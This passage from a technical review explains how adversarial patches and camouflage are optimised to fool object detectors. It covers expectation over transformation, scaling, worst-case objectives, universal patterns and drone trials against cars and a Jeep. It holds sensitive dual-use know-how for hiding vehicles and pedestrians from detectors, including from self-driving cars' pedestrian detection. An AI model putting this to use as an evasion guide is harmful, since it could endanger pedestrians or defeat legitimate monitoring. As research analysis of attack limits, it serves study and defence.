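Even a single random view gives an unbiased estimate, provided the attacker draws it from $T$ without favouring views where the pattern already works. Five fixed zooms don't meet this condition. Their average gradient is exact for those five sizes but doesn't correct the pattern at the sizes between them, which explains the gaps in the cat experiment.

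The estimate still contains random error. If the gradient for one texel varies between views with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average over a batch of $n$ views has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Suppose the true average gradient is 1 and the batch has 40 views. If the views are similar and $\sigma$ is 0.2, the standard error is about 0.03, and nearly every step moves the texel in the right direction. If the views vary widely and $\sigma$ is 5, the standard error is about 0.8, and roughly one batch in ten moves the texel the wrong way. The attacker needs four times as many views to halve the error. The best colour also differs more between varied views, which can shrink the average gradient itself and leave a weaker pattern, however long the optimisation runs.

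### Why averaging over scales favours coarse structure

Suppose a pattern has a row of four texels. In a close view, each texel fills one pixel. From twice as far away, each pixel covers two texels, so both receive the same gradient. The second column of the table lists invented gradients, which are the amounts $J$ rises when each texel becomes one unit brighter. The last two columns give the total effect of a fine design (light, dark, light, dark) and a coarse design (light, light, dark, dark), where light raises a texel's brightness by one unit and dark lowers it by one.

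| View | Gradients of the four texels | Fine design | Coarse design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close | +3, −1, +1, −3 | +8 | +4 |
| Close, camera slightly moved | −1, +3, −3, +1 | −8 | +4 |
| Twice as far | +1, +1, −1, −1 | 0 | +4 |
| Average | +1, +1, −1, −1 | 0 | +4 |

An attacker who optimised only for the first view would choose the fine design, because it is twice as effective there. A small camera movement shifts the fine stripes by one pixel and swaps light with dark, so the design then makes the target easier to detect. From farther away, its light and dark texels blend into grey and have no effect. The average gradient points towards the coarse design, which works in all three views.

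The example assumes that coarse blocks help equally at every distance, which may not be true of real networks. It also assumes that the simulated views cover a wide range of sizes. With the turtle's narrow 20% range of distances, averaging gives the attacker little reason to abandon fine detail.

### Adding cloth, ink and solid shapes

Most variants of EOT keep the algorithm and change the transformations. Rotating and resizing a flat image is enough for a sheet of cardboard, but not for a shirt that wrinkles as its wearer moves. For Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, the solution was to measure the wrinkles. They printed a checkerboard on a T-shirt, filmed someone wearing it and tracked the corners of the squares from frame to frame. They then fitted a smooth warp called a thin-plate spline, which moves a point $q = (x,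 y)$ on the cloth in each direction by

$$\Delta(q) = a_0 + a_1 x + a_2 y + \sum_i c_i\, U(\lVert q - q_i \rVert), \qquad U(r) = r^2 \log r.$$

The first three terms shift, stretch and slant the whole cloth. The sum bends it locally around the tracked corners $q_i$.

Xu and colleagues also fitted a quadratic formula that converts each digital colour into its printed appearance, and used it in place of a penalty for unprintable colours. To simulate each view, they bent the cloth, converted the colours, then resized, rotated and blurred the person, and finally changed the light in the scene.

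The resulting shirt hid its wearer from YOLOv2 57% of the time in physical tests and 74% in digital ones. A shirt printed with the patch of Thys and colleagues hid its wearer 18% of the time in physical tests. The two shirts differ in several ways, but shirts that Xu and colleagues designed without the cloth warp also had low success rates.

For solid objects, the attacker can replace the warp with a 3D renderer, as with full-surface textures. *AdvReal* (2025) combines the two approaches by optimising a patch on flat images and rendered 3D scenes at the same time. The patch is meant to hide pedestrians from the detectors of self-driving cars under varying viewpoints, distances and body shapes.

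### Scaling the patch to the target

Targets in overhead images vary greatly in size. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (Lian, Mei and colleagues, 2022) therefore scales a square patch to a fixed share $r$ of the area of each aircraft's bounding box. If the box is $w$ by $h$ pixels, the patch is $\sqrt{r\,w\,h}$ pixels wide. With a share of 10%, a box of 60 by 40 pixels gets a patch about 15 pixels wide. The method combines this scaling with random noise, rotation and lighting changes.

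The patches lowered average precision by up to 87.86% for detectors used in the optimisation and up to 85.48% for others. These figures are for the whole method, which also used a new objective, so they do not show how much the scaling contributed. The patches also worked in physical tests on scaled-down scenes.

The scaling rule is accurate when the same aircraft appears at different distances, because the patch and the aircraft shrink together. It is less accurate when the aircraft themselves differ in size, because a printed patch has a fixed size and covers a larger share of a small aircraft than of a large one. Scaling also sets only the number of pixels the patch covers, and does not reproduce the blur and other changes that distance causes.

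### Building coarse structure into the pattern

The worked example suggests that averaging over enough scales removes useless detail by itself. An attacker can also remove it directly by blurring the patch before pasting it into each simulated view, as Shrestha and colleagues did for drone images and Tan and colleagues did for T-shirts.

*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, a study by Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, instead uses superpixels, which are irregular groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. Before every simulated view, a clustering program divides the pattern into a chosen number of superpixels and fills each one with its average colour. During backpropagation, every pixel receives the average gradient of its superpixel. The optimisation can therefore change a superpixel's colour but cannot add stripes inside it. It can also move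 the boundaries, because the program recomputes the superpixels at each step.

Bagley and colleagues tested the patches digitally against YOLOv2 on photographs of people. The table gives the detector's average precision.

| Pattern | Average precision |
|---|---|
| No patch | 100 |
| Random patch | 92.23 |
| Patch of Thys and colleagues | 24.97 |
| 4,000 superpixels | 22.23 |
| 3,600 superpixels | 16.28 |
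| Superpixels applied only after optimisation | 30.64 |

The structure helped only when it was part of the optimisation. The better of the two results may partly reflect selection, because Bagley and colleagues trained patches with many different settings. The gain was small or absent against other detectors. The patch with 3,600 superpixels lowered Faster R-CNN's score to 71.11, compared with 72.55 for the older patch, and it did worse than the older patch against YOLOv5s.

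The physical tests used a digital screen in front of life-size cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities, so the patch could be changed without moving anything else. The screen also showed plain black and random noise as controls. A camera filmed the cut-outs from 2 to 9 m away, at up to 45 degrees to either side and 20 degrees up or down. The superpixel patches lowered YOLOv2's scores more than the older patch did at most distances and angles, and sometimes still worked at the steepest angles.

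All the optimised patches tended to weaken with distance, but erratically, with sudden jumps in the detector's scores. When real people carried the patches, both the older design and the one with 4,000 superpixels failed in most of the positions and rotations tried. Bagley and colleagues also ran physical tests on other detectors but considered the results too poor to report.

Superpixels are still fairly fine for long-range use. A patch with 3,600 of them is about as fine as a 60 by 60 grid, so a camera needs at least 60 pixels across the patch to record every superpixel. The attack was no longer effective below about 1,000 superpixels, or roughly a 32 by 32 grid. Neighbouring superpixels can have similar colours, so the structure that matters may be coarser than these grids. However, the tests ended at 9 m, so they did not measure how much of the pattern would survive at 100 m.

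### Optimising for near and far together

Short test distances remain common. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) ran 20 trials at each combination of distance and angle, and its patch worked best at 1 to 1.5 m. Cheng and colleagues instead designed their patch for the whole range over which detectors reliably find pedestrians, up to about 41 m.

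They identified two reasons why earlier patches fail at a distance. First, shrinking a patch does not reproduce how it looks from far away, so they modelled haze, blur and camera processing. Second, near and far views require different coarse patterns. At close range, both coarse and fine structure can influence the detector. At long range, only coarse structure remains, but changing it to suit the distant view can spoil the close one.

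Cheng and colleagues showed this conflict in digital tests by optimising two patches that differed only in their random starting pattern. One became better at short range and the other at long range, and their average success rates were only 56% and 43%.

To reduce the conflict, they reserved the coarse structure for distant views and the fine structure for close ones. In simulated close views, they pasted only a small crop of the pattern, so that corrections from those views could not easily change its overall layout. They also divided the optimisation into two stages. The first used more distant views to establish the coarse structure. The second used more close views to add detail, with a penalty on changes to the coarse structure:

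$$L_2 = L_{\mathrm{adv}} + \sum_b \sigma_b\, \lVert B_b(p_1) - B_b(p_2) \rVert^2.$$

Here $L_{\mathrm{adv}}$ measures how well the detector still finds people, $p_1$ is the finished pattern from the first stage, and $p_2$ is the pattern being optimised. $B_b$ blurs a pattern by a set amount, and $\sigma_b$ is the weight of the comparison at that blur level. Blurring removes fine changes, so they add almost nothing to the loss, while coarse changes add a lot. Digital success averaged 73% with both measures, 66% without the cropping and 56% without either measure.

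The finished patch averaged 74% against YOLOv5 in the main physical test. Cheng and colleagues also tried eight other distances, and those results show more clearly where the patch worked.

| Distance | Optimised patch | Random patch | No patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| 9 m | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| 15 m | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| 21 m | 93% | 0% | 0% |
| 28 m | 97% | 15% | 0% |
| 38 m | 73% | 1% | 2% |
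| 45 m | 65% | 20% | 29% |
| 50 m | 100% | 100% | 98% |

Without the patch, the detector found nearly everyone from 15 to 38 m, so the patch caused almost all the misses at those distances. At 50 m the patch was unnecessary because the detector missed people even without it. The patch was weakest at 5 and 9 m, which suggests that the two measures reduced but did not remove the conflict between near and far distances.

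The patch was less effective against detectors it was not designed for: its average success rate ranged from 26% against Faster R-CNN to 63% against Deformable DETR. When Cheng and colleagues optimised a patch against two versions of Mask R-CNN together, it hid people 75% to 87% of the time from five other detectors, including YOLOv5.

The success rate also depends on what counts as a detection. YOLOv5 sometimes missed a person wearing clothing made with this method but drew a small box around a human-like shape in the pattern. Such a box could still alert someone watching a surveillance screen. When Cheng and colleagues counted any such box as a detection, the clothing's success rate fell from 76% to 38%.

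Cheng and colleagues also tested whether stronger random changes would let ordinary EOT work at the same distances. They made three patches with the T-shirt method, using its usual range of colour changes and noise for the first, three times that range for the second and ten times for the third. Average success fell from 22% to 10% and then to 8%. The extra variation made the optimisation harder but did not reproduce what distance does to an image, and in this test simulating distant views accurately helped far more.

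## What expectation over transformation cannot achieve

Expectation over transformation (EOT) improves a pattern's average effect over the views the attacker simulates. It cannot restore detail the camera loses, and the pattern can still fail in some views even if its average effect is good. The real views may also differ from the simulated ones. Even with a perfect simulation, a single printed design has to work for every vehicle and view, although each might need a different one.

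### Detail that never reaches the detector

Blur and pixel sampling are nearly linear, so the formula for the turtle's rendered views also roughly describes an image recorded from one camera position:

$$y = Hp + b,$$

where $p$ and $b$ are again the pattern and the rest of the scene, and the matrix $H$ now includes the camera's blur. Suppose a change $n$ to the pattern satisfies $Hn = 0$. Then

$$H(p + n) + b = Hp + Hn + b = Hp + b.$$

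The two patterns look different up close but produce the same image, so any detector gives the same output for both. For example, if one pixel averages a row of four texels, brightening the first and third by 10 levels and darkening the second and fourth by 10 levels leaves the pixel unchanged. All the changes that leave every pixel unchanged form the null space of $H$.

The optimisation cannot improve this part of the pattern. If $g$ is the gradient of the attack's objective with respect to the image pixels, the gradient with respect to the texels is $H^{\top} g$. Its component along $n$ is

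$$n^{\top} H^{\top} g = (Hn)^{\top} g = 0.$$

Each step therefore leaves that component unchanged, so some of the attacker's random starting colours can survive into the final print unless a separate smoothing term removes them.

The null space can be very large. The 2 m roof patch of Shrestha and colleagues has 65,536 texels but covers only about 1,300 pixels when seen from 40 m. At that distance, at least 64,000 independent changes to the texels in each colour channel, or 98% of the total, would leave the image the same.

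EOT uses many camera positions, each with its own $H$. Detail that disappears in one view may appear in another, where the camera is closer or the pixel grid has shifted, but it can help the attacker only in the views where it appears. Some detail disappears however the pixels line up, because a lens passes no stripes finer than a limit set by its diameter. For the 100 mm lens in the earlier example, with the truck 5 km away, that limit is a stripe pair about 2.8 cm wide.

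Coarser detail usually survives faintly. In the same example, stripe pairs 20 cm wide kept 0.4% of their contrast. An attacker who could edit the image file might compensate by increasing the stripes' contrast hundreds of times, but painted stripes cannot have more contrast than black and white. Even a difference of 255 brightness levels would shrink to about one level, which sensor noise would easily hide.

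An attack may still succeed with only the coarse structure that remains. Cheng and colleagues' patch still hid people 97% of the time at 28 m. But getting more of the design's detail into the image requires a larger pattern or a closer or sharper camera, and the attacker usually controls only the pattern's size.

In digital reconstructions of real scenes, Yuan and Zhang kept the patch and camera in place and changed only the virtual camera's focal length. Zooming out weakened the patch's effect, while zooming in strengthened it until it levelled off or the surroundings were cropped out. Zooming out also shrank the target object, so the test does not isolate the effect of lost detail in the patch. Larger patches generally worked better, but patches of every size failed outside a certain range of distances and angles.

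### A good average can hide failures

Suppose a pattern hides a vehicle 90% of the time in 60% of the sampled views, and 10% of the time in the rest. Its average success is

$$0.6 \times 90\% + 0.4 \times 10\% = 58\%.$$

A second pattern hides the vehicle 45% of the time in every view. An attacker who maximises the average hiding rate chooses the first pattern, but a drone pilot can circle to the side where that pattern works poorly. From there, the detector finds the vehicle 90% of the time with the first pattern and 55% with the second.

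EOT also averages the detector's scores, and this average can improve without any more attacks succeeding. If the detection threshold is 0.40, lowering a score from 0.30 to 0.10 improves the average, but the object was already undetected. Shrestha and colleagues reduced this problem by ignoring pixels where the network's vehicle probability had fallen below a set level. The optimisation then concentrated on the parts of the vehicle that the network still recognised.

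An attacker can instead optimise for the least favourable view:

$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p}\; \min_{t \in T}\; J(t(p)).$$

$J$ again measures how well the attack works in one view. In the example, this objective selects the second pattern, which raises the worst result from 10% to 45% but lowers the average from 58% to 45%.

The worst-case objective is also harder to optimise. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, explain that all the weight falls on whichever case is currently worst. Correcting that case can make another one the worst, so the optimisation becomes unstable and may neglect the other cases. Their solution is a compromise between the worst case and the average. With $K$ groups of views, each with a weight $w_i$ and an average attack strength $J_i$, it becomes

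$$\max_{p}\; \min_{w}\; \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i J_i(p) + \frac{\gamma}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \left(w_i - \frac{1}{K}\right)^2,$$

where the weights are not negative and add up to 1. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, only the worst group counts. When $\gamma$ is very large, all groups count equally, as in ordinary EOT. The algorithm alternates between one step that improves the pattern and one that shifts weight towards the groups where the attack is weakest.

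In tests that added faint changes to small image files, this method achieved average improvements of 9% to 35% over a standard attack. Wei and colleagues' results with worst-case camera settings are more relevant to printed patches. Average success was 96% with those settings, compared with 68% for random ones.

Worst-case optimisation helps only if the attack has some chance of working in every view. A camera at street level cannot record a patch on a truck's roof, so every design is equally useless from that view. If the attacker includes it, all designs get the same worst-case score and the optimisation has no basis for choosing between them. The attacker therefore has to leave that view out of the optimisation, even though an observer can still use it.

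### One fixed patch from many positions

In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang measured how unevenly a single patch can perform. They compared their photographs of seven objects with two digital predictions from the same camera positions. For one, they warped the flat patch and pasted it into the image, as simple versions of EOT do. For the other, they attached the patch to the object's surface in a 3D reconstruction of the scene. The table gives the share of images in which a classifier produced the intended wrong label.

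| Distance | Viewing angle | Photographs | Pasted patch | 3D reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 0–15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2% | 57.7% | 31.7% |
| Under 1 m | over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0% |
| 1–3 m | 0–15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0% | 47.2% | 53.4% |
| 1–3 m | over 45° | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| Over 3 m | 0–15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
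| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |
| All | all | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

The pasted patch gave a fairly accurate overall average but predicted 60% success in close oblique views, where the real patch almost never worked. Yuan and Zhang attribute this discrepancy to pasting, which can preserve a front-facing appearance that a real patch loses when the camera moves to the side. An attacker who optimised with such a simulation would count successes that the real patch would not achieve.

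The 3D reconstruction was much more accurate at close range. Beyond 3 m it overestimated success by 15 to 17 percentage points, and its overall average was near-perfect partly because underestimates elsewhere offset some of that error. Yuan and Zhang therefore based their larger digital tests on near and medium distances.

Those tests used 59 scenes of everyday objects and 28 driving scenes. For each scene, the researchers optimised a patch from one starting view, then rendered 2,457 images, varying the camera's position, direction and zoom. In the everyday scenes, they also varied the strength of EOT for patches meant to produce a chosen wrong label. Without EOT, these patches hardly worked across the range of views. Weak EOT helped a little, and strong EOT greatly widened the range of distances and angles at which the patches worked. Strengthening the random changes further brought no consistent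 benefit.

Changes of shape, size and position accounted for most of the improvement. Patches optimised only with blur, noise and compression, or only with reduced resolution, almost always failed. Simulating blur makes a patch tolerate blur but does not prepare it for a new viewing angle. These failures are consistent with the benefit Cheng and colleagues gained from simulating a camera, because their method also resized and moved the patch.

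In the driving scenes, the patches' effective range was lopsided because cars pass roadside signs on one side. It also differed between the two detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR. Whether moving the camera by a given amount ended an attack could therefore depend on the direction of movement and the detector.

### When the simulated views are wrong

An attacker chooses the views for EOT before knowing where the camera will be. Suppose a pattern succeeds in 80% of the simulated views, but 30% of the real views fall outside the simulated range. If the pattern also succeeds in 80% of the real views within that range, its overall success rate could be anywhere from 56% (0.7 × 80%) to 86%, depending on how it performs in the views the attacker never tested.

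Simulating a wider range reduces this risk, but usually involves a trade-off. In *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020) optimised patches to make the classifier ResNet50 give 100 different wrong labels, with full knowledge of the network. They pasted each patch into 512 images. When they optimised over a wider range of rotations, average success over all angles rose, but peak success fell. They suggest that different parts of a patch compete when it is optimised over many rotations, so the patch is less specialised for any one rotation.

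Size had the greatest effect. Success dropped sharply when the patch was narrower than about 30% of the image's width. Patches optimised at large sizes worked better when shrunk than patches optimised at small sizes did when enlarged, which Fendley and colleagues attribute to the larger patches relying less on individual pixels. These results may not apply to long-range cameras, because a patch on a vehicle seen from the air fills far less than 30% of the image's width.

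Placing a patch somewhere other than where it was optimised to go mattered mainly when the attack was already difficult. For the 15 labels that were hardest to produce, Fendley and colleagues optimised some patches for the parts of the image that least influenced the classifier. These patches succeeded 50% of the time there, but 19% of the time in random positions. For the 15 easiest labels, patches optimised for the most influential parts succeeded 96% of the time there and 94% in random positions.

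A pattern can also undergo a kind of distortion that the attacker never simulated. Xu and Singh (2022) studied this in *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, using faint patterns added to the whole image. They distorted each pattern in 738 random ways before adding it to the test images. They counted a distorted pattern as successful if it still changed the classifier's label for more than 60% of the images.

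One pattern was optimised with simulated fog and another with a general mixture of changes to colour, shape and fine detail. The table shows the share of distorted patterns that succeeded.

| Distortion in the test | Optimised with fog | Optimised with general mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 95.2% | 78.8% |
| Snow | 69.5% | 77.8% |
| Motion blur | 10.1% | 81.0% |
| JPEG compression | 3.9% | 73.3% |
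| Small rotations, shifts and similar changes | 0.1% | 58.3% |

The fog pattern worked best in fog but was nearly useless under most other distortions. The general mixture scored 16 percentage points lower in fog but worked fairly well under all the distortions. An attacker who doesn't know what conditions to expect can therefore gain a lot from a suitably broad simulation. However, these patterns covered every pixel and Xu and Singh printed none of them, so the percentages do not carry over to a patch a few dozen pixels wide. When Cheng and colleagues increased the random colour changes and noise for their printed patches, success fell.

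The number 738 comes from a formula for random sampling. To estimate a success rate to within $\psi$ with a probability of error of at most $\phi$, it is enough to draw

$$n \geq \frac{1}{2\psi^2} \ln\frac{2}{\phi}$$

distortions. With both values at 0.05, the result is 738. This many samples will almost certainly show how well a pattern handles the simulated fog. Even a million samples would not show whether real fog behaves in the same way.

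### One design for every vehicle and view

A design for one known image can exploit that image's exact light, background and vehicle position. A universal pattern has to work for all of them. If $J_i(p)$ measures how well pattern $p$ works in case $i$, then

$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_i\big[J_i(p)\big] \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_i\Big[\max_{p} J_i(p)\Big].$$

The left side of the inequality uses one pattern for every case, while the right side uses the best pattern for each case. The two sides are equal only if a single pattern is best for practically every case. The inequality does not give the size of the gap, so Shrestha and colleagues measured it.

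They chose 24 nearly overhead views of two pickups that SegFormer-B0 located without a patch. They picked these at even intervals, without considering how well any attack had worked on them. For each view, they optimised a separate 2 m patch and compared it with universal patches optimised over 855 training views. One version of each patch was limited to printable colours and coarse detail, and the other had no limits on colour or detail. The last two columns give the share of the vehicle's pixels that the network stopped labelling as vehicle.

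| Patch | Successful attacks | Pixels lost under the patch | Pixels lost outside the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal, printable | 41.7% | 25.2% | 3.0% |
| Universal, unrestricted | 58.3% | 34.1% | 6.5% |
| Single view, printable | 100% | 48.0% | 26.2% |
| Single view, unrestricted | 100% | 48.4% | 47.0% |

The last column is the most informative, because any opaque sheet can interfere with the part of the vehicle it covers. A patch made for one view also erased much of the vehicle around it, while a universal patch had little effect beyond its own edges.

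The single-view results are an upper bound, because Shrestha and colleagues optimised those patches without EOT or the simulated printing process and then tested each on the same image. No attacker could optimise paint for a specific image this way, because the pattern has to be in place before the camera takes the picture. Comparing the two unrestricted patches is fairer, since neither used the printing simulation. In that comparison, the loss outside the patch fell from 47.0% to 6.5%. The test covers only two vehicles and one segmentation network, so the gap may differ for detectors.

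Shrestha and colleagues found that an unrestricted universal patch erased only 3.3% of vehicle pixels outside the patch on its own training views, compared with 2.2% on new views. The main difficulty was therefore making one patch work across so many views, rather than generalising to new vehicles. Another printable patch, made for only four fixed views, erased 20% to 28%, depending on how the optimisation represented the colours.

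Much of a universal patch's success can also come from simply covering what is behind it. Over the full set of test views, a plain grey square succeeded 8.2% of the time, compared with 12.7% for the printable patch and 26.5% for the unrestricted one. The usual control, an unoptimised printed design, succeeded only 0.1% of the time. Optimisation therefore appears to help much less when the patch is compared with a grey square, which suggests that controls should include a plain cover as well as a printed design.

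### What more computation and better renderers can change

Faster computers and more realistic simulations can certainly improve patterns, but it would be optimistic to expect them to remove these limits. Shrestha and colleagues at first failed to attack the segmentation network UPerNet-Swin-T, with a success rate of 0.5%. After they changed the objective and how the optimisation chose colours, the rate rose to 5.9%, compared with 0.3% for the unoptimised design. A failed attack may therefore show only that the optimisation was poor.

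No amount of computing can make a detector respond to detail that is missing from its input. Better optimisation can only reduce the effort an attacker wastes on it. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, address one source of this waste. When a renderer draws a distant vehicle, it may take colours from only a few scattered texels, so only those receive a correction. Their method copies each correction to nearby texels so that whole areas of the texture change together, which makes better use of the available pixels without adding any.

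More computation can help the attacker reduce the number of weak views. Liang and colleagues rank the views by how badly the attack is doing and give priority to the worst. They remove from each easier view's gradient any component parallel to the gradients of the views ranked above it. Together with the copied corrections, this raised attack success by an average of 13.46% across distances and 11.03% across angles compared with earlier methods.

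The correction does not remove the conflict between views. Suppose the best direction of change for two colours is (2, 0) in a difficult view and (−1, 1) in an easier one. The plain average is (0.5, 0.5), which improves the difficult view and leaves the easier one unchanged. After the correction, the second direction becomes (0, 1) and the average becomes (1, 0.5). The difficult view now improves twice as fast but the easier one gets worse, which may be a good trade for the attacker.

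A better renderer helps most when the simulation is inaccurate. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) argues that a renderer's ability to reproduce real scenes "largely determines the upper bound of attack performance". The large gains from Cheng and colleagues' camera model are also evidence that realism matters. But even if a renderer reproduces haze accurately, the attacker still needs to know how thick the haze will be, which camera the other side will use and where that camera will fly. Without that information, the attacker has to prepare for many possibilities and accept the loss of peak performance that Fendley and colleagues measured.

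Computation can also bring a universal pattern closer to the best possible compromise, but it cannot remove the need to compromise. Shrestha and colleagues tried three other objectives for their printable patch, and none worked better than the original. Their unrestricted universal patch erased 2.2% of the vehicle pixels outside the patch after 1,000 optimisation steps, on a sample of the test views. A version with 3,000 steps erased 3.6% on the full set. Both figures are far below the 47.0% for single-view patches, although the single-view test used only images from almost directly above.

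Narrowing the task is likely to help more than additional optimisation steps. An attacker who knows that one type of truck will be parked in one direction, beneath a predictable flight path, can optimise the pattern for far fewer cases. The four-view patches suggest that narrowing the task could make a pattern much stronger, but it would leave the truck more exposed if someone turned it around or flew a different route.

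## What trials with overhead cameras found

Trials of printed patches under overhead cameras have produced conflicting results. In one, patches on car roofs cut a detector's confidence by up to 80%. In another, a drone filmed patches on and around a Jeep, and the patches failed in every frame. The trials differed in camera height, detector and definition of success, and each used only a few vehicles.

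### Patches pasted onto aircraft

Early work on overhead detection used only image files. Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection*, looked for a way to hide large military equipment from software that searches drone footage. Camouflage nets are hard to put over an aircraft quickly, and the aircraft's outline may still show. But if an analyst sees only what the software flags, a patch that fools the software may be enough.

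A group that included researchers from the Dutch Ministry of Defence used adversarial patches to attack YOLOv2's detection of aircraft in satellite and other overhead images. They optimised each patch on 2,200 image sections and tested it on 850 others. Because they rotated the patch through all 360 degrees during optimisation, the designs were mostly circular patterns, which look much the same at any rotation.

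The table gives the detector's average precision. As in the tests by Thys and colleagues, the score without a patch is 100 by definition.

| Patch | Width as a share of the aircraft's box | Random noise | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, on the aircraft | 20% | 52.3 | 5.6 |
| Small, on the aircraft | 10% | 94.0 | 37.8 |
| Large, beside the aircraft | 20% | 99.0 | 83.3 |

The large patch hid the most aircraft, but random noise of the same size alone removed nearly half the score. The small patch is better evidence that the design matters, because noise of that size did little. Two even smaller patches worked no better than one small patch, and a less colourful version was much weaker.

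Adhikari and colleagues also shrank the large patch to half its width without optimising it again. The shrunken patch still worked, scoring about 24 points below noise of the same size, but it was weaker than the patch made for that size, which scored 56 points below the noise.

In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022), Adam Van Etten pasted patches onto vehicles in drone photographs from the VisDrone collection. The patches were on average 24% easier to detect than the vehicles they were meant to hide, so a defender could search for the patches instead.

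### What any cover does to a detector

A size-matched control is an unoptimised object of the same size as the patch, put in the same place. It shows how much of the patch's effect comes from just covering part of the vehicle.

That share can be large. The table gives attack success rates against four detectors in Shrestha and colleagues' simulated city. The optimised patch is the 2 m version in printable colours.

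| Detector | Optimised patch | Unoptimised design | Unoptimised result as a share of the optimised one |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 5.1% | 3.4% | 67% |
| Faster R-CNN | 2.9% | 1.1% | 38% |
| FCOS | 5.3% | 4.9% | 92% |
| YOLOv8n | 4.1% | 3.7% | 90% |

Shrestha and colleagues conclude that merely applying an object accounts for between half and nine tenths of the raw success rate against detectors, but the share in their figures for Faster R-CNN is little more than a third. For FCOS, optimising the patch added only 0.4 percentage points.

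The choice of control also matters, because random noise can be too weak a comparison. Woo and Lee optimised strips to be pasted around a car and varied the penalty for abrupt colour changes. At the best setting, the strips lowered the detector's objectness score by 81%. At the highest penalty, they became almost a single colour but still lowered the score by 47%, compared with 21% for random noise. The optimisation had still chosen that colour, so these strips were not an unoptimised control.

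Random noise is also a poor control for a coarse design at long range, because fine noise blends into grey. A better control might shuffle the optimised patch's colours in blocks of the same size. That would show whether the arrangement matters or only the colours.

All the studies described here except Van Etten's compared their optimised patches with unoptimised ones in digital tests. None of the trials with printed patches included an unoptimised printed patch as a control.

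### Cars filmed from 40 and 60 metres

Du and colleagues filmed cars in a side street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 m up, and in a car park from a drone at 60 m. They printed 1.19 by 0.84 m patches for the car roofs. They also printed strips, 3.2 m by 20 cm, to lay around a car, so that a driver could park inside the pattern without altering the vehicle.

The target was a YOLOv3 detector trained on overhead photographs of cars. The table gives each parked car's average objectness score with the pattern divided by its score without it.

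| Car and light | Roof patch, 40 m | Strips, 40 m | Roof patch, 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, sun | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| White, sun | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Grey, shade | 0.26 | not tested | not tested |
| White, shade | 0.20 | not tested | not tested |
| Blue, shade | not tested | not tested | 0.21 |

The roof patches had a large effect in the side street. In the car park, their effect varied widely between cars. The grey and white cars, both parked in the sun, were much less affected at 60 m than at 40 m, as expected from the loss of detail with range. But the two places also differed in camera and viewing angle, and Du and colleagues had optimised a separate patch for each place, so height may not be the cause.

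Cars without patches often scored about 0.9, and Du and colleagues used a detection threshold of 0.5. With a patch that gave a ratio of 0.25, such a car would average 0.23 and usually go undetected. At a ratio of 0.75, it would average 0.68, and the detector would probably still find it in most frames.

The digital tests give a rough idea of how much the printed patches achieved just by covering the roof. In these tests, random patterns lowered scores by 29% in the side street and 51% in the car park, compared with 71% and 88% for optimised patches. The printed patches lowered scores by 66% to 80% in the side street, including on moving cars. This is far more than the 29% for random patterns there, which is good evidence that the design contributed.

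The car park results are less convincing. The printed patches lowered the grey car's score by 49% and the white car's by 25%, no more than digital noise did on average. Only the blue car's 79% drop was clearly larger. Printed noise might have behaved differently from digital noise, so a printed control would have been much more informative.

In digital tests in the side street, the strips lowered scores by 81%, more than the roof patch did. When printed, however, the strips were less effective than the patch on both cars. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips depend on their exact position around the car, while a roof patch moves with the car. This explanation is plausible, but the printed comparison involved only two cars.

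That comparison reuses footage from the earlier trial. Woo and Lee describe the filming as their own, but the caption of their results table credits Du and colleagues, and all eleven scores and both frame totals match the earlier trial. Shrestha and colleagues therefore use the same footage on both sides of the argument, citing Du and colleagues as evidence that printed patches work from above and Woo and Lee as independent evidence of a gap between digital and physical results.

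Du and colleagues also gave the attacker favourable conditions. They had full access to the detector and optimised the patches on 780 photographs of the side street and 500 of the car park, the same places where they later tested them. The trial shows that a patch can work in a familiar place from a known height. A test from 60 m cannot establish their conclusion that such attacks are a real threat to the processing of satellite images.

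### A Jeep in the desert

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a less controlled test. Researchers from the RAND Corporation and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology hired a drone photographer to follow a Jeep around a desert property in California. The photographer shot most of the 22 videos from 400 feet (122 m), though the drone descended towards the Jeep in some.

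The researchers fixed patches 4 feet (1.2 m) square to the Jeep's roof and placed others on the ground along its route. They ran four versions of Faster R-CNN on the footage. One was trained only on everyday photographs, and the other three had additional training on images from satellites, aircraft or a low-flying drone.

These patches had a different purpose from those of Du and colleagues. The optimisation increased the detector's overall error, which produced false detections on the patch and sometimes suppressed detections of real objects elsewhere. Hartnett and colleagues note that such a patch would be a poor way to hide the vehicle carrying it, because the false detections would still draw attention to the same spot. They attached the patches to the Jeep so that they could film them against many backgrounds.

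They looked for false detections on the patch as well as for missed objects, and found no frame in which a patch worked as intended. They judged this by inspecting the detector's output, without measuring average scores, so they might not have noticed a modest drop in confidence.

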